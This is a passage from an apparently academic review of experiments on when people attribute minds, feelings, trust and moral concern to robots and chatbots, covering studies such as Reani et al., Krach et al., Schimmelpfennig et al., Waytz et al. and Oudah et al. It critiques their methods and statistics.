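The results for experience were different. Jennie had the highest average, 17, although it cannot speak, and ChatGPT scored well below it despite its fluency. This order would be very surprising if conversation were the main reason people attribute feelings to machines. Jennie's looks may not fully explain its score, since its description also mentioned emotional support, realistic movements and responses to touch.

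The chatbots Replika and Wysa make a somewhat closer comparison, because both offer emotional support through empathic text conversations. Replika has a virtual body like a human's, while Wysa has one like a penguin's, and people thought Replika more capable of feeling. This favours looks, but not decisively, because the chatbots' purposes also differ. Replika is a companion and Wysa is a mental health service. Any two real products differ in too many ways for us to be confident which difference affected the ratings.

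### Writing style, photograph and name

Varying each feature separately avoids this problem. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) did this with a simulated financial adviser. Its picture was either a photograph of a man or an image of a computer, and its name was either "David" or a code such as "bot#156". Its style was either friendly, with small talk, or distant and procedural. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,256 people to one of the eight possible combinations. After asking the adviser how to invest their savings, participants rated how human-like it seemed, from 1 to 7.

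| Feature | Human-like version | Machine-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 4.00 | 3.71 | 0.29 |
| Picture | 3.95 | 3.75 | 0.20 |
| Name | 3.86 | 3.85 | 0.01 |

The adviser's communication style had the clearest effect (p = 0.005). The photograph's effect was at the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.050), and the name had almost no effect. Reani and colleagues conclude that communication style matters most.

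The best guess from these figures is that style had a larger effect than the photograph, but the experiment does not establish this. The two effects differ by only 0.09 points, and the standard error of that difference, calculated from the reported t statistics, is about 0.13. A repeat of the experiment could easily find a larger effect for the photograph. Style also included more cues than the photograph did, since it covered tone, small talk and signals such as "thinking" dots on the screen.

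One comparison suggests that a human picture can fail to make an adviser seem more human-like without human-like writing. When David had a photograph but wrote like a machine, he seemed 0.65 points less human-like than when he also wrote like a person. The adviser with no human-like features, which had a picture of a computer and a code instead of a name, seemed 0.57 points less human-like than that same version of David. The photograph and the name therefore added nothing, at least in this pair of groups.

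All of these effects are small, and the eight versions together explained 1.6% of the variation in ratings. Almost all the rest came from differences between people who had seen the same version. The standard deviation across all participants was 1.64 points. How readily a person sees programs as human-like probably matters far more than whether the program has a human name such as David.

Participants also rated only how human-like the adviser seemed, not whether it had a mind. So this is a fair comparison of style with a photograph, but only for their effect on perceived human-likeness.

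### A sociable robot and a humanoid one

In *Beyond human-likeness*, 42 young men played rock-paper-scissors against robots while their brains were scanned. The study used two robots to separate looks from sociability. One was a humanoid with a head, torso, arms and fingers. The other was a small machine with a forklift and no human-like features except its eyes. When the humanoid lost, it lowered its arms and shook its head. When the forklift robot lost, it pouted, slammed its forklift on the table and drove around in circles.

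The researchers measured activity in brain regions associated with thinking about other people's minds. They also asked participants how much fun each opponent was, how intelligent and competitive it seemed, and how much sympathy they felt when it lost, but not whether the robots had minds. Participants found the forklift robot more fun and more competitive than the humanoid.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that brain activity would rise with human-likeness, from the computer to the forklift robot, the humanoid and finally the human. It did so in the regions where activity differed between opponents. After seeing the ratings, they swapped the two robots to order the opponents by what they called socialness, and this order fitted somewhat better. Because they had not predicted this second order in advance, the result for socialness is exploratory, and the researchers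 say it needs a direct test.

The better fit also rests on very little. A linear trend of this kind gives the four opponents weights of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so the two versions amount to:

human-likeness trend = 3(human − computer) + (humanoid − forklift robot)

socialness trend = 3(human − computer) + (forklift robot − humanoid)

Both include the large difference between the human and the computer. They differ only on the two robots, and direct comparisons found no significant difference between the robots in any of these regions. Across the whole brain, only the nucleus accumbens, which is better known for its role in reward, responded significantly more to the forklift robot. That may just mean the robot was more fun to play against.

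The robots' eyes also make it difficult to use this experiment as evidence against looks. The forklift robot had expressive, animated eyes, while the humanoid's eyes were just two lights. Given how much eyes raised ratings in Hietanen's experiments, part of what the researchers call socialness may have come from the forklift robot's face.

The experiment better supports the idea that knowledge matters. During each game, participants saw the same screen whichever opponent they were playing, which showed only a scorecard, a countdown and pictures of the three moves. Any difference in their brain activity must have come from what they remembered or believed about the opponent. Those beliefs were partly about strategy, since the researchers had told them that the robots were trying to win and that the computer chose at random. But participants had also met the robots and watched videos of them,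 so they may have been remembering how the robots looked.

### The same robot behaving differently

The fairest way to test behaviour is to keep the robot the same and change what it does. In *Mind Perception in HRI*, Cucciniello, Sangiovanni and colleagues (2023) showed 146 people videos of Pepper, the humanoid from the politeness experiment, giving a man an attention test. In the friendly version, Pepper encouraged him and spoke informally. In the authoritarian version, it stared at him and warned him that time was running out, and in the neutral one, it looked away and gave no feedback. Each participant watched two of the versions and chose which Pepper was more capable of each of 18 things, such as feeling pain or planning.

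Pepper's behaviour affected which feelings people saw in it. Among those who compared the friendly and authoritarian versions, 95% judged the friendly one more capable of joy, and 91% judged the authoritarian one more capable of rage. Behaviour also affected how much agency they saw in it. Three-quarters of those who compared the friendly and neutral versions judged the friendly one more capable of thought.

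These percentages don't measure how much mind people saw in Pepper. Someone certain that no robot can feel rage still had to pick a version, and would naturally pick the one that sounded angry. The choices about hunger suggest that this happened. Nothing in Pepper's behaviour related to food, yet 88% chose the friendly version over the neutral one as more capable of hunger, perhaps because it seemed livelier. The versions also differed a little in appearance, because the researchers made Pepper's eyes yellow, white or red to suit its manner.

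Changing a robot's manner does not always affect how people perceive its mind. Cucciniello and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment in which a humanoid robot had either an emotional, talkative personality or a competitive one. Ratings of its mind did not differ significantly between the two.

Tatsukawa, Takahashi and colleagues (2019), in *Android Pretending to Have Similar Traits of Imagination as Humans*, changed only what a robot said about its own imagination. Students sat next to a very lifelike android, looked at ten inkblots with it, and said which animal each one brought to mind. The android named an animal too, either before or after the student. A hidden camera let the experimenter see what the student had written down, so the android could give the same answer every time, six times out of ten, or never. Afterwards, the students rated its capacity to feel from 1 to 5:

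| Matching answers | Android answered first | Android answered second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.76 | 2.15 |
| 6 of 10 | 2.82 | 2.97 |
| All 10 | 2.99 | 2.37 |

On average, students credited the android with more feeling when it answered first (2.86 against 2.50), while ratings of its agency hardly changed. The rise of 0.36 points is about 9% of the scale, or roughly half a standard deviation as calculated from the paper's error variance. The paper's far larger Cohen's d of 2.57 seems to be based on standard errors instead of standard deviations. The rise is close to the effect of showing the face of another robot, Kaspar, in Gray and Wegner's experiment.

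The reason is less clear. Tatsukawa and colleagues suggest that an android that answers second seems to be merely copying, and nearly everyone who heard it repeat all ten of their answers suspected this. But the lowest rating came from students who heard the android answer second and disagree every time, when it could not have been copying them. In the middle row of the table, answering first did not raise the rating. Each group had only 12 to 15 students, so much of this pattern could be due to chance.

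Language models could give robots much richer behaviour than these scripts. In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) had 34 people talk to a two-armed robot called IVO, which answered questions about a university building and accepted a package. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini chose the robot's words for half of the participants, and a hidden person typed them for the rest. The robot's body, voice and movements were the same in both cases.

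After each of four interactions, participants said whether an AI or a human was in control. They were right 52% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. They usually answered "AI", doing so after 53 of the 68 interactions with the language model and 50 of the 68 with the hidden person (calculated from the reported errors).

This fits the view badly. If people judged a robot mainly by its words, we might expect them to attribute a real person's words to a person at least a little more often. Perhaps they had already made up their minds from the robot's appearance, synthetic voice and slow replies. But Hriscu and colleagues had designed the model's replies to imitate the human operators, and questions to a receptionist give neither much chance to show character. The researchers also asked only who was controlling the robot, and someone could be sure it was an AI and still believe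 that the AI could think.

### Whether words can outrank a body

Defenders of the view that looks matter more can fairly reply that few of these studies changed a robot's body, so they cannot show that a body matters less than words. A study that uses only text can detect only the effects of text, just as a study of photographs can detect only the effects of looks.

The experiments with Pepper and the android are fair tests of whether behaviour matters when the body stays the same. To rank the two, a single experiment would have to change both and ask the same question about every combination. Using M for the average rating of, say, the capacity to feel pain, it would compare

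effect of body = M(android, plain speech) − M(metal robot, plain speech)

effect of speech = M(metal robot, emotional speech) − M(metal robot, plain speech)

A fourth group, who met an android with emotional speech, would show whether the two effects add up. They may not, since David's photograph seemed to have no effect when he wrote like a machine. An android with impersonal, formulaic speech might similarly lose any advantage its face gave it.

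Yam and colleagues' online experiment with Kaspar comes closest to this design, though it compared the effect of a face with that of knowledge rather than speech. Reading that robots cannot feel lowered people's ratings of Kaspar's capacity to feel by more than seeing its face raised them. Among people who had read this, seeing the face had little effect. But the text was so blunt that it may have changed what people were willing to say more than what they believed.

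Even in a perfect experiment, whether looks or speech mattered more would depend on how much each was varied. An experimenter could make looks have the larger effect by comparing a metal box with a lifelike android while barely altering the speech, or make speech have the larger effect by doing the reverse. The comparison therefore needs a specified range of bodies and of speech, and a sensible choice would be the range found in products that people actually use. On that basis, speech might well matter more for chatbots, which differ mostly in how they write, and less for robots, whose bodies range from vacuum cleaners to androids.

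Findings about a robot's behaviour on screen may not apply to a robot in the room either. Cucciniello and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Wallkötter and colleagues, in which the way researchers introduced a robot and the way it behaved both affected mind perception in virtual settings, but not in real-world ones. If this holds more generally, the effects of Pepper's manner may be weaker in person than on video.

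## Whether ratings, behaviour and brain scans reveal belief in a mind

These views differ partly because they rest on different ideas of what counts as seeing a mind. The experiments on faces and eyes mostly measured ratings, while the politeness experiments measured how people treated a computer. The Google engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient seems to have held a considered belief. The views may conflict less than they seem to, because a humanlike appearance could raise ratings, and people could be polite to a computer, without anyone believing that a machine feels.

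### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose Ana has just had her blood pressure taken by the clinic's robot, and it smiled when she put the cuff on correctly. She might then do all of the following:

| Evidence | What Ana does | Why she might do it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Gives the robot 3 out of 7 for feeling pleasure | It smiled, and the lowest score seemed harsh |
| Unprompted talk | Tells a friend that the robot "was pleased with me" | This is the quickest way to describe what happened |
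| Social behaviour | Thanks the robot as she leaves | She thanks anyone or anything that helps her |
| Considered belief | Decides, after thinking about it, that the robot feels nothing | She thinks it is just a program playing an animation |

Ben, by contrast, might suspect that the robot can suffer but give it the lowest rating and leave without a word, because he would feel foolish doing anything else. So people's ratings, talk and behaviour can suggest beliefs they don't hold, or fail to reveal beliefs they do.

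Over-attribution is most worrying when it involves considered belief, which is the hardest of these to measure. Researchers can ask people to think carefully before they answer, but they still learn only what people say they believe.

Some researchers would say that Ana attributes pleasure to the robot without believing that it feels any. Thellman and Ziemke (2019), in *The Intentional Stance Toward Robots*, compare this to watching Donald Duck chase two chipmunks. We explain the chase by saying that he is angry, though we know he has no mental states. Datteri (2025) objects that attributing a mental state to something just means believing that it has that state. On his account, Ana's rating and remark are only evidence of what she attributes, and researchers often infer attribution from such evidence too quickly.

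This is partly a dispute about a word, but Datteri's list of possible attitudes shows why the inference is risky. Someone could say "the robot wants me to sit down" while holding any of them. She may believe that the robot really has a desire, or think that the sentence is true only because of something non-mental, such as a line in its program. She may be treating the robot as a character in a story, or just using the word "wants" to predict what it will do next. She may also have no view on whether it wants anything.

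### The chatbot that 75% of people rated as conscious

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, found a very large gap between participants' ratings and what they said in their own words. In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday topics such as food. They knew it was a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim human characteristics. Participants then rated it on ten attributes, using five-point scales. 90% gave it one of the top two scores for intelligence, 78% for empathy and 75% for consciousness.

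The researchers also asked what, if anything, had made participants feel they were or were not talking to a human. About 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5%, or at most five people, mentioned consciousness.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that the scale may have given people the idea. Someone who has just spent four minutes discussing recipes with a chatbot may not wonder whether it is conscious until she sees the word in a questionnaire. She might then take it to mean something like "alert" and agree. The other ratings give this some support. The attributes included having a soul, yet no more than 30% of people gave the chatbot one of the two lowest scores on any attribute. More people would probably deny, on reflection, that a chatbot has a soul. Many may have given it good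 marks because they enjoyed the chat.

Alternatively, people may have thought the chatbot was conscious but had no reason to say so. They were asked what made it seem human, and people usually answer such questions with a clue. Someone asked how she knows her neighbours are at home, for example, will mention the light in the window. Although 90% rated the chatbot as intelligent, only 8.8% mentioned its intelligence, so people can leave out a trait even when most of them see it.

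That comparison also shows that the gap between ratings and mentions is unusually large for consciousness. If people had mentioned consciousness as often as intelligence, relative to their ratings of each, about 80 would have done so. The comparison is rough because intelligence is easier to notice in a conversation, but fewer than 0.5% mentioned warmth, which is also easy to notice.

The counts are also imprecise. The researchers used an AI model to sort the answers into 38 categories, and even two human raters agreed only a little better than chance (an average kappa of 0.28, where 1 is perfect agreement). A remark that the chatbot "seemed aware of what I meant" could easily have been counted as perspective-taking.

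The scale probably produced a good part of the 75%, although we can't tell how much from the open question. If participants answered the questions in the order the paper describes them, they had just read the word "conscious" and still didn't use it, which suggests that consciousness was not prominent in their thinking. To find out what they believed, the researchers would have needed to ask openly what, if anything, participants thought the chatbot experienced, and to ask some of them before they saw any scales.

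### Perceiving capacities and ascribing a mind

People may credit a robot with several mental capacities and still not conclude that it has a mind. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, distinguish mind perception from mind ascription. Mind perception is inferring what a robot can sense, feel or work out, often quickly and from cues. Mind ascription is explicitly deciding that the robot has a mind.

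Koban and Banks reanalysed six studies in which 967 people met or watched Ray, a humanoid robot that a hidden person controlled. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Ray had each of 20 capacities. They also answered yes or no to whether it had a mind. About half said yes, with the proportion ranging from roughly 30% to 56% between studies. (The paper's table gives 70% for one study, but the regression for that study implies 30%, so the table probably has its yes and no columns reversed.)

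Only perceived feeling clearly predicted a yes answer. Each extra point on the feeling scale multiplied the odds of a yes by 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance to about 64%. The link was weaker for sensing and acting, such as moving independently (1.40), and not reliable for social and moral capacities (1.08).

Participants answered both sets of questions after seeing Ray, so their answers don't show which judgement came first. They might have seen feeling in Ray and then decided that it had a mind, or decided that it had a mind and then raised their feeling ratings to match. People who said that Ray had a mind also didn't necessarily think it could feel. The average feeling rating was below the midpoint of the scale in all six studies, including those in which most people said it had a mind.

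Koban and Banks also gave people no way to say that they didn't know. Thellman, Bergsten and colleagues (2026) added that option in *Realist, Anti-realist, or Agnostic?*, a pilot study with 66 people in Sweden. Asked about today's robots, 71% chose the statement that robots lack genuine thoughts and intentions, 24% said they didn't know, and three people said that robots have them.

This is very different from the half who said that Ray had a mind. The Swedish participants judged robots in general and had not just watched one talk, which may explain much of the difference. "Thoughts and intentions" also concern agency more than feeling, so even this study did not measure whether people believe that robots feel.

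The pilot tested whether people's answers were stable. Participants said whether robots could ever have thoughts and intentions, considered a list of claims about minds and machines, and then answered again. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer both times. This fits a settled belief, but people may also have wanted to be consistent with what they had said a few minutes earlier.

### When the measures disagree

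Such conflicts are common. Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke (2022), in *Mental State Attribution to Robots*, reviewed 155 studies and found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. They also found conflicting results from different sources of evidence, such as people's reports, behaviour and brain responses. The review treats the field's many terms as names for much the same thing. But measures that regularly conflict may be measuring different things, which is a reason to prefer Koban and Banks's distinction.

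Thellman and Ziemke point out that people may describe a robot's behaviour in mental terms and then deny, when asked directly, that it has a mind. But people attributed less mind to the chatbot in their own words than in their ratings. So we can't correct for the difference by assuming that direct questions always exaggerate or always understate what people think.

People have less control over their non-verbal responses than over what they say, and *An Implicit, Non-Verbal Measure of Belief Attribution to Robots* (2020) reasonably points out that verbal answers may be rationalisations. But non-verbal responses also need interpreting, so they aren't necessarily the better guide when the two disagree. Heart rate and the stress hormone cortisol can rise when someone speaks to a panel of virtual characters, but *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* (2025) notes that they also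 rise during stressful tasks that involve nobody else. A rise therefore shows that the person is under stress, but doesn't show that she thinks the characters are judging her.

### Brain activity during a game

Some brain regions are particularly active when people think about other minds, so brain scans may seem to avoid this problem. In *Can Machines Think?*, Krach, Hegel and colleagues (2008) scanned 20 young men while they played a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The men believed they were playing against four opponents they had met beforehand: a laptop, a pair of Lego arms that pressed buttons, a childlike humanoid called BARTHOC Jr., and a man. In fact, all the opponents' moves were random.

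Activity in two brain regions, the medial frontal cortex and the right temporo-parietal junction, rose steadily as the opponent changed from the laptop to the Lego arms, then the humanoid, then the man. Participants also rated the more human-like opponents as more intelligent and more fun. Krach and colleagues concluded that people implicitly attribute mental states to machines such as humanoid robots, though less than they do to humans.

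The experiment is good evidence that people process a game against a humanoid differently from a game against a laptop. But the men's temporo-parietal junction was more active when they played against every opponent, including the laptop, than when they pressed buttons in alternation. This activity therefore doesn't establish that they believed an opponent had a mind, unless they also believed the laptop had one.

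A likelier explanation is that the game made the men try to predict their opponent. Krach and colleagues told them to win each series and also to reach a high score. According to the paper, cooperating always earned at least as many points as defecting, but a player could beat his opponent only by defecting. The men therefore had to keep guessing what the other player would do, which is what the researchers intended when they chose these instructions. Someone can ask "what will it do if it thinks I'll defect?" about a computer program without believing that the program has thoughts.

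The same regions also have other functions, and the temporo-parietal junction, for example, responds to lifelike movement and helps people tell their own actions from those of others. The men had watched the robots press buttons before the scan, and Krach and colleagues suggest that imagining those movements contributed to the brain activity. The humanoid had also turned towards the men between games, which the Lego arms could not do.

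We can put the problem in terms of probability:

odds of belief after the scan = odds before × P(activity | belief) ÷ P(activity | no belief)

As an invented example, suppose that 5% of people believe a robot has a mind, and that the brain activity appears in 90% of believers and 60% of non-believers, because both groups are trying to predict the robot. Seeing the activity in someone's scan multiplies the odds that they are a believer by only 1.5, which raises the probability from 5% to about 7%. A scan is strong evidence of belief only if the activity is rare in non-believers, and Krach's result for the laptop suggests that it isn't.

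There is better evidence that believing an opponent is human affects this activity. *The role of social cognition in decision making* describes an experiment in which people thought they were playing against either a human or a computer, although the play was identical. Regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active when they thought the opponent was human. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* also concludes that people's beliefs about their opponent explain the differences in such games. But believing that an opponent is human is not the same as believing that a robot has a mind. In Krach's experiment, the men may have been sure that BARTHOC was a machine and assumed that it ran a cleverer program than the Lego arms did.

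Krach and colleagues cite an earlier researcher, Rilling, who left open two explanations for why these brain regions are active when people play games against computers. Players may see the computer as having human attributes, or the regions may also help people reason about the hidden states of things that aren't human. We can't tell from the scans which explanation is right.

The men's other behaviour is just as ambiguous. Some talked to BARTHOC or insulted it, and some waved at it after the scan, but nobody did this to the laptop or the Lego arms. Yet the men made about the same mix of choices against all four opponents, roughly 60% competitive, and took about the same time to choose. The questionnaire covered fun, intelligence, competitiveness and sympathy, but had no question about whether the robots had minds, which would have been the most direct question about belief.

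### What a sound measure needs

Researchers have no standard questionnaire to use. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for good self-report measures of the mental states people attribute to humanoid robots, and only 11 qualified for their review. The studies above suggest that a better measure would need four things.

A questionnaire should ask about agency and experience separately, in words that are hard to misread. "Conscious" can mean alert, and people said Ray had "a mind" even though average ratings of its feelings were low. Asking whether the robot can feel pain, as opposed to detecting damage, is less ambiguous.

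People also need to be able to answer "none". Participants who had to choose which version of Pepper was more capable of hunger could not say that neither was. A scale that starts at "strongly disagree" is better, but Thellman and colleagues note in their Swedish pilot that graded scales treat having a mind as a matter of degree, which is controversial. A simple solution is to first ask whether the robot can feel anything at all, with "no" and "don't know" as separate answers, and then ask only those who say yes how much it can feel. Offering non-mental descriptions also helps. Thellman and Ziemke cite experiments by Fiala and colleagues in which people could say either that a robot "knew" where a box was or that it "identified" the location. The participants preferred not to use mental terms.

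People can give answers they don't mean, so some studies should penalise insincere answers. This is easier for questions about agency, because researchers can check what a system does. Thellman and Ziemke recommend the false-belief task, which psychologists developed for studying children. A robot sees someone put a ball in a box, and someone moves the ball while the robot is away. Participants then predict where the robot will look, and researchers could let them bet on their prediction. A bet on the box would suggest that they expect the robot to act on an outdated belief, although they might think of that belief as only a stored location.

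Researchers can't use bets to measure whether people believe a robot feels pain, because no one can verify the answer. They could instead let participants give up part of their payment to spare a robot something that would hurt if it could feel. But participants might pay because they dislike watching or want to seem kind. To account for these motives, researchers would have to let them choose in private, and compare their choice with what they would pay to spare an equally appealing robot that they are sure cannot feel.

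Finally, researchers should measure the same people more than once, ideally over weeks. *Are artificial agents perceived similarly to humans?* notes that studies comparing artificial agents with humans have mostly looked at effects within an hour of the experiment. If Ana rates the robot's capacity for pain at 3 on her first visit and at 1 a month later, the first rating was probably just an impression. If she still rates it at 3 after learning how the robot works, and still pays to spare it, she probably believes that it can feel. The visits would need to be far enough apart that she isn't repeating an answer she remembers.

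## Whether seeing a mind leads to trust and moral concern

If Ana decides that the clinic's robot has some kind of mind, she might follow its advice more readily or feel bad about leaving it in a cupboard overnight, but she might do neither. People can believe that a dog feels a great deal without trusting it near food, and they can rely on a calculator for years and then throw it away without guilt. Trust and moral concern therefore need separate evidence, and a cue that raises one may not affect the other.

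### A car called Iris

Some of the evidence that seeing a mind leads to trust comes from a driving simulator experiment. In *The Mind in the Machine*, Waytz, Heafner and Epley (2014) randomly assigned 100 people to one of three cars. The first was an ordinary car. The second could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter explained its features. The third could drive itself in the same way, but it also had a name (Iris), a gender, and a recorded human voice that explained its features from almost the same script the experimenter used.

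Participants drove for about six minutes and answered questions about the car. On a second drive, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a practically unavoidable crash. The measure of trust combined answers to eight questions, such as how willing people were to give up control to the car, with two signs of calm after the crash: how little their heart rate rose and how little they seemed startled on video.

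By this measure, people trusted Iris more than the plain self-driving car, by about half a standard deviation (d = 0.48). The clearest difference was in how calm they stayed (0.68). Reported trust did not differ significantly between the two cars (p = 0.14). It was about 0.3 standard deviations higher for Iris, as calculated from the published effect sizes, but with about 33 people per group, a difference of that size would often not reach significance. The Association for Psychological Science's *Making Self-Driving Cars More Human May Gain Drivers’ Trust* says that Iris's drivers reported more trust, but this is clear only in comparison with the ordinary car.

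Calmness is a doubtful measure of trust. People said they trusted the plain self-driving car far more than an ordinary car, yet they were no calmer when it crashed. A friendly voice may soothe people without making them trust the car more.

Participants also rated Iris higher for having a mind, and Waytz and colleagues calculated that these ratings statistically accounted for much of the link between the type of car and trust. But participants rated the car's mind only on how smart it was and how well it could feel what was happening around it, anticipate what was about to happen, and plan a route. Saying that a car anticipates and plans well is close to saying that it drives well, so it is unsurprising that people who thought so also trusted its driving. None of the questions concerned pain or fear. The calculation also placed all three cars on one scale, which mixed the effect of the name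 and voice with the effect of the car driving itself. The experiment therefore gives some support to a link between perceived agency and trust, but almost no evidence about perceived feeling.

### A more human-like chatbot in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, whose first study used the chatbot that 75% of people rated as conscious, ran a second, much larger study to test trust. They recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and told them they would be chatting with an AI model.

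The researchers varied the chatbot's design and its sociability independently. With the human-like design, the chatbot had a name such as Alex and a human emoji, wrote informally, and sent replies of differing speed and length. With the machine-like design, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral tone. A sociable chatbot was warm, asked follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while an unsociable one kept to facts and the task.

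People rated the chatbot with both a human-like design and sociability 0.386 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than the chatbot with neither. The design alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone 0.181, so the two effects added up. Ratings also rose for six of the other nine attributes, which by elimination included warmth, feelings and having a soul, so the chatbot seemed slightly more able to feel. Ratings of consciousness, competence and intelligence did not rise significantly.

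To measure trust, the researchers used a trust game. The participant starts with 100 points, worth real money, and sends some number of them, x, to the chatbot. The researchers triple whatever she sends, and the chatbot decides how many points, y, to return. She finishes with

100 − x + y

If she sends 60 points, the chatbot has 180. She ends up with 130 if it returns half and 40 if it returns none. She gains only if the chatbot returns more than she sent, so the amount she sends is a reasonable measure of how much she trusts it.

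People sent almost the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least (d = 0.002). A result like this can mean that the experiment was too small to find a difference, so Schimmelpfennig and colleagues added an equivalence test. They chose 0.20 standard deviations as the smallest effect worth caring about, and the test ruled out effects that large in either direction. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the reported t statistic, runs from about −0.11 to 0.12.

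This is good evidence that making this chatbot more human-like had little or no effect on trust. It is weaker evidence against the chain from cue to trust, because the early links moved so little. Perceived human-likeness rose by only about 0.32 standard deviations, again calculated from the t statistic. Suppose, for illustration, that every standard deviation of human-likeness raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, which would be a fairly strong link. The expected rise in trust would then be

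0.32 × 0.3 ≈ 0.10 standard deviations

This is inside the confidence interval. Even if a chatbot's manner affects how much of a mind people see in it, and that affects how much they trust it, only part of the change carries through at each step. A modest change in manner may therefore have almost no effect on trust.

The game may also have been unlikely to show an effect, because the researchers told participants that the AI would try to maximise its own points, and an AI that does so returns nothing, however friendly it was beforehand. But there was no significant overall rise in trust on the questionnaire either, which asked, among other things, whether people trusted the chatbot's information.

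People sent more messages to the most human-like chatbot (d = 0.25), even though they didn't trust it more. They may have enjoyed it more, or they may just have had more to respond to, since it asked follow-up questions and wrote more.

The results differed between countries. In Brazil, people who used more human-like versions reported more trust in the chatbot and were more inclined to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but little sociability lowered both. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture. They may be right, but these analyses were exploratory, with only about 100 people per version in each country. They also involved 108 comparisons with the plainest chatbot (three versions, six outcomes and six countries). About five of these would reach significance by chance even if human-like design had no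 effect.

Like the first study, this one used only text, everyday topics and GPT-4o, a 2024 model that is fairly sociable even without special instructions. The results might differ in a spoken conversation with someone frightened about a diagnosis. Because of an upload problem, the researchers did not register their analysis plan before collecting the data, though they say they followed it.

### When sounding like a machine helps

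Human-like cues could even reduce trust if people value machines for being unlike people. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026) looked for this effect in two experiments in Germany, reported in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*.

In the first study, 862 people read a news-style article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Different versions of the article described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither. Each version also emphasised either the risks of AI or the progress it could bring.

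Among people who read about the risks, machine-like wording raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale. Human-like wording raised it by 0.28, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Among people who read about progress, the effects were about 0.00 and −0.12, respectively, as calculated from the reported coefficients. The wording therefore seems to have reassured people who read about the risks and to have had no effect on the others. The two estimates for the risk group are too close to establish that machine-like wording raises trust more than human-like wording.

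In the second experiment, 868 people asked a chatbot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to Kai, which had a human avatar and a warm style, and others to InfoBot, which had a picture of a chip and wrote concisely. People who talked to Kai felt a much stronger personal relationship with it (0.54 points higher), but they did not trust it more. Trust in Kai was an estimated 0.15 points lower, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.37 to 0.07, so any gain in trust from its human-like features was probably tiny.

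Kai gave people a stronger sense of social presence, and people who felt more social presence also trusted the chatbot more. This alone would predict a gain in trust of 0.26 points for Kai, which suggests that something else about Kai cancelled it. Perhaps a chatty style seems out of place in a science lesson. But the link between social presence and trust is only a correlation, and people may have felt more social presence because they already trusted the chatbot.

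Neither experiment measured whether people saw a mind in the chatbot. Together with the six-country study, the two experiments suggest that making a chatbot friendlier increases how close people feel to it more reliably than how much they trust it.

### One game for generosity and one for trust

The missing step is to compare perceived mind directly with what people do. Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, had 730 people play two games for money with bots whose pictures ranged from very machine-like to very human-like. One was a trust game like the one above. The other was a dictator game, in which the participant decides how much to give the bot and gets nothing back, so the gift measures generosity.

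Participants also rated the bots' minds. Bots that seemed more able to feel (experience) received larger gifts in the dictator game, and bots that seemed more able to plan and act (agency) received more in the trust game. Perceived experience accounted for 91% of the variation in gifts, and perceived agency for 65% of the variation in trust. These figures are less impressive than they look because they are based on average results for each picture, and the reported statistics suggest there were only six pictures. They don't measure how well one person's view of a bot predicts what that person will do. The pictures may also have differed in other ways, such as attractiveness.

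Oudah and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, telling 150 new participants that the bot could or could not feel pain, and that it could or could not plan and control itself. People gave more to a bot described as able to feel pain and entrusted more to one described as able to plan and control itself. Each effect held whether or not the bot was said to have the other ability.

This makes sense, since there is little point in being kind to something that feels nothing or in investing with something that cannot carry out a plan. It also explains how a cue could raise moral concern without changing trust. Sad eyes, for example, might make a robot seem more able to suffer but no more capable, in which case people should treat it more kindly but rely on it no more than before.

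The other experiments fit this pattern fairly well. Iris seemed better at anticipating and planning, and people trusted it more by some measures. The chatbot in the six-country study seemed warmer but no more competent, and people did not trust it more. If the pattern holds, people would have given this chatbot more in a dictator game, but the study did not include one.

Agency makes a bot better at cheating as well as at repaying. Participants in Oudah's experiments knew only that the bots could interact socially and make decisions, and they seem to have taken self-control as a good sign. They might have taken it as a bad sign if they had been told, as Schimmelpfennig's participants were, that the AI was trying to earn points for itself.

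The descriptions also gave people information that they would have to get from the bot's face in real life. Once people had read what the bot could do, its picture no longer had a detectable effect in either game. With 150 people, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, but the result is plausible, since someone who has just read that a bot cannot feel pain has less reason to study its face. The experiment shows that perceived mind can affect generosity and trust, but not how much a face contributes when nobody describes the bot's abilities.

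### What makes harming an AI seem wrong

Giving a bot some money is a mild form of concern. Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024), in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, asked about harm. They showed 1,163 people in the United States pairs of imaginary AIs and asked which of the two it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions covered 11 features, of which each participant saw seven, and the level of each feature varied at random. This is a conjoint experiment, a method that market researchers use to find out which features of a product matter to buyers. Because the features vary independently, researchers can estimate the effect of each by comparing how often people choose AIs with and without it:

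effect of a human-like body = share chosen with a human-like body − share chosen with no body

All 11 features made harm seem more wrong. The largest effects came from a human-like physical body and from four kinds of sociable or moral behaviour: expressing emotions, recognising them in others, cooperating with humans, and acting on moral judgements.

The result for bodies suggests that a human-like cue can raise moral concern, although participants only read the words "human-like physical body". It is less clear whether they cared because they saw more of a mind. A body might suggest a capacity for pain, or people might dislike the thought of attacking anything shaped like a person, as they might dislike stabbing a doll.
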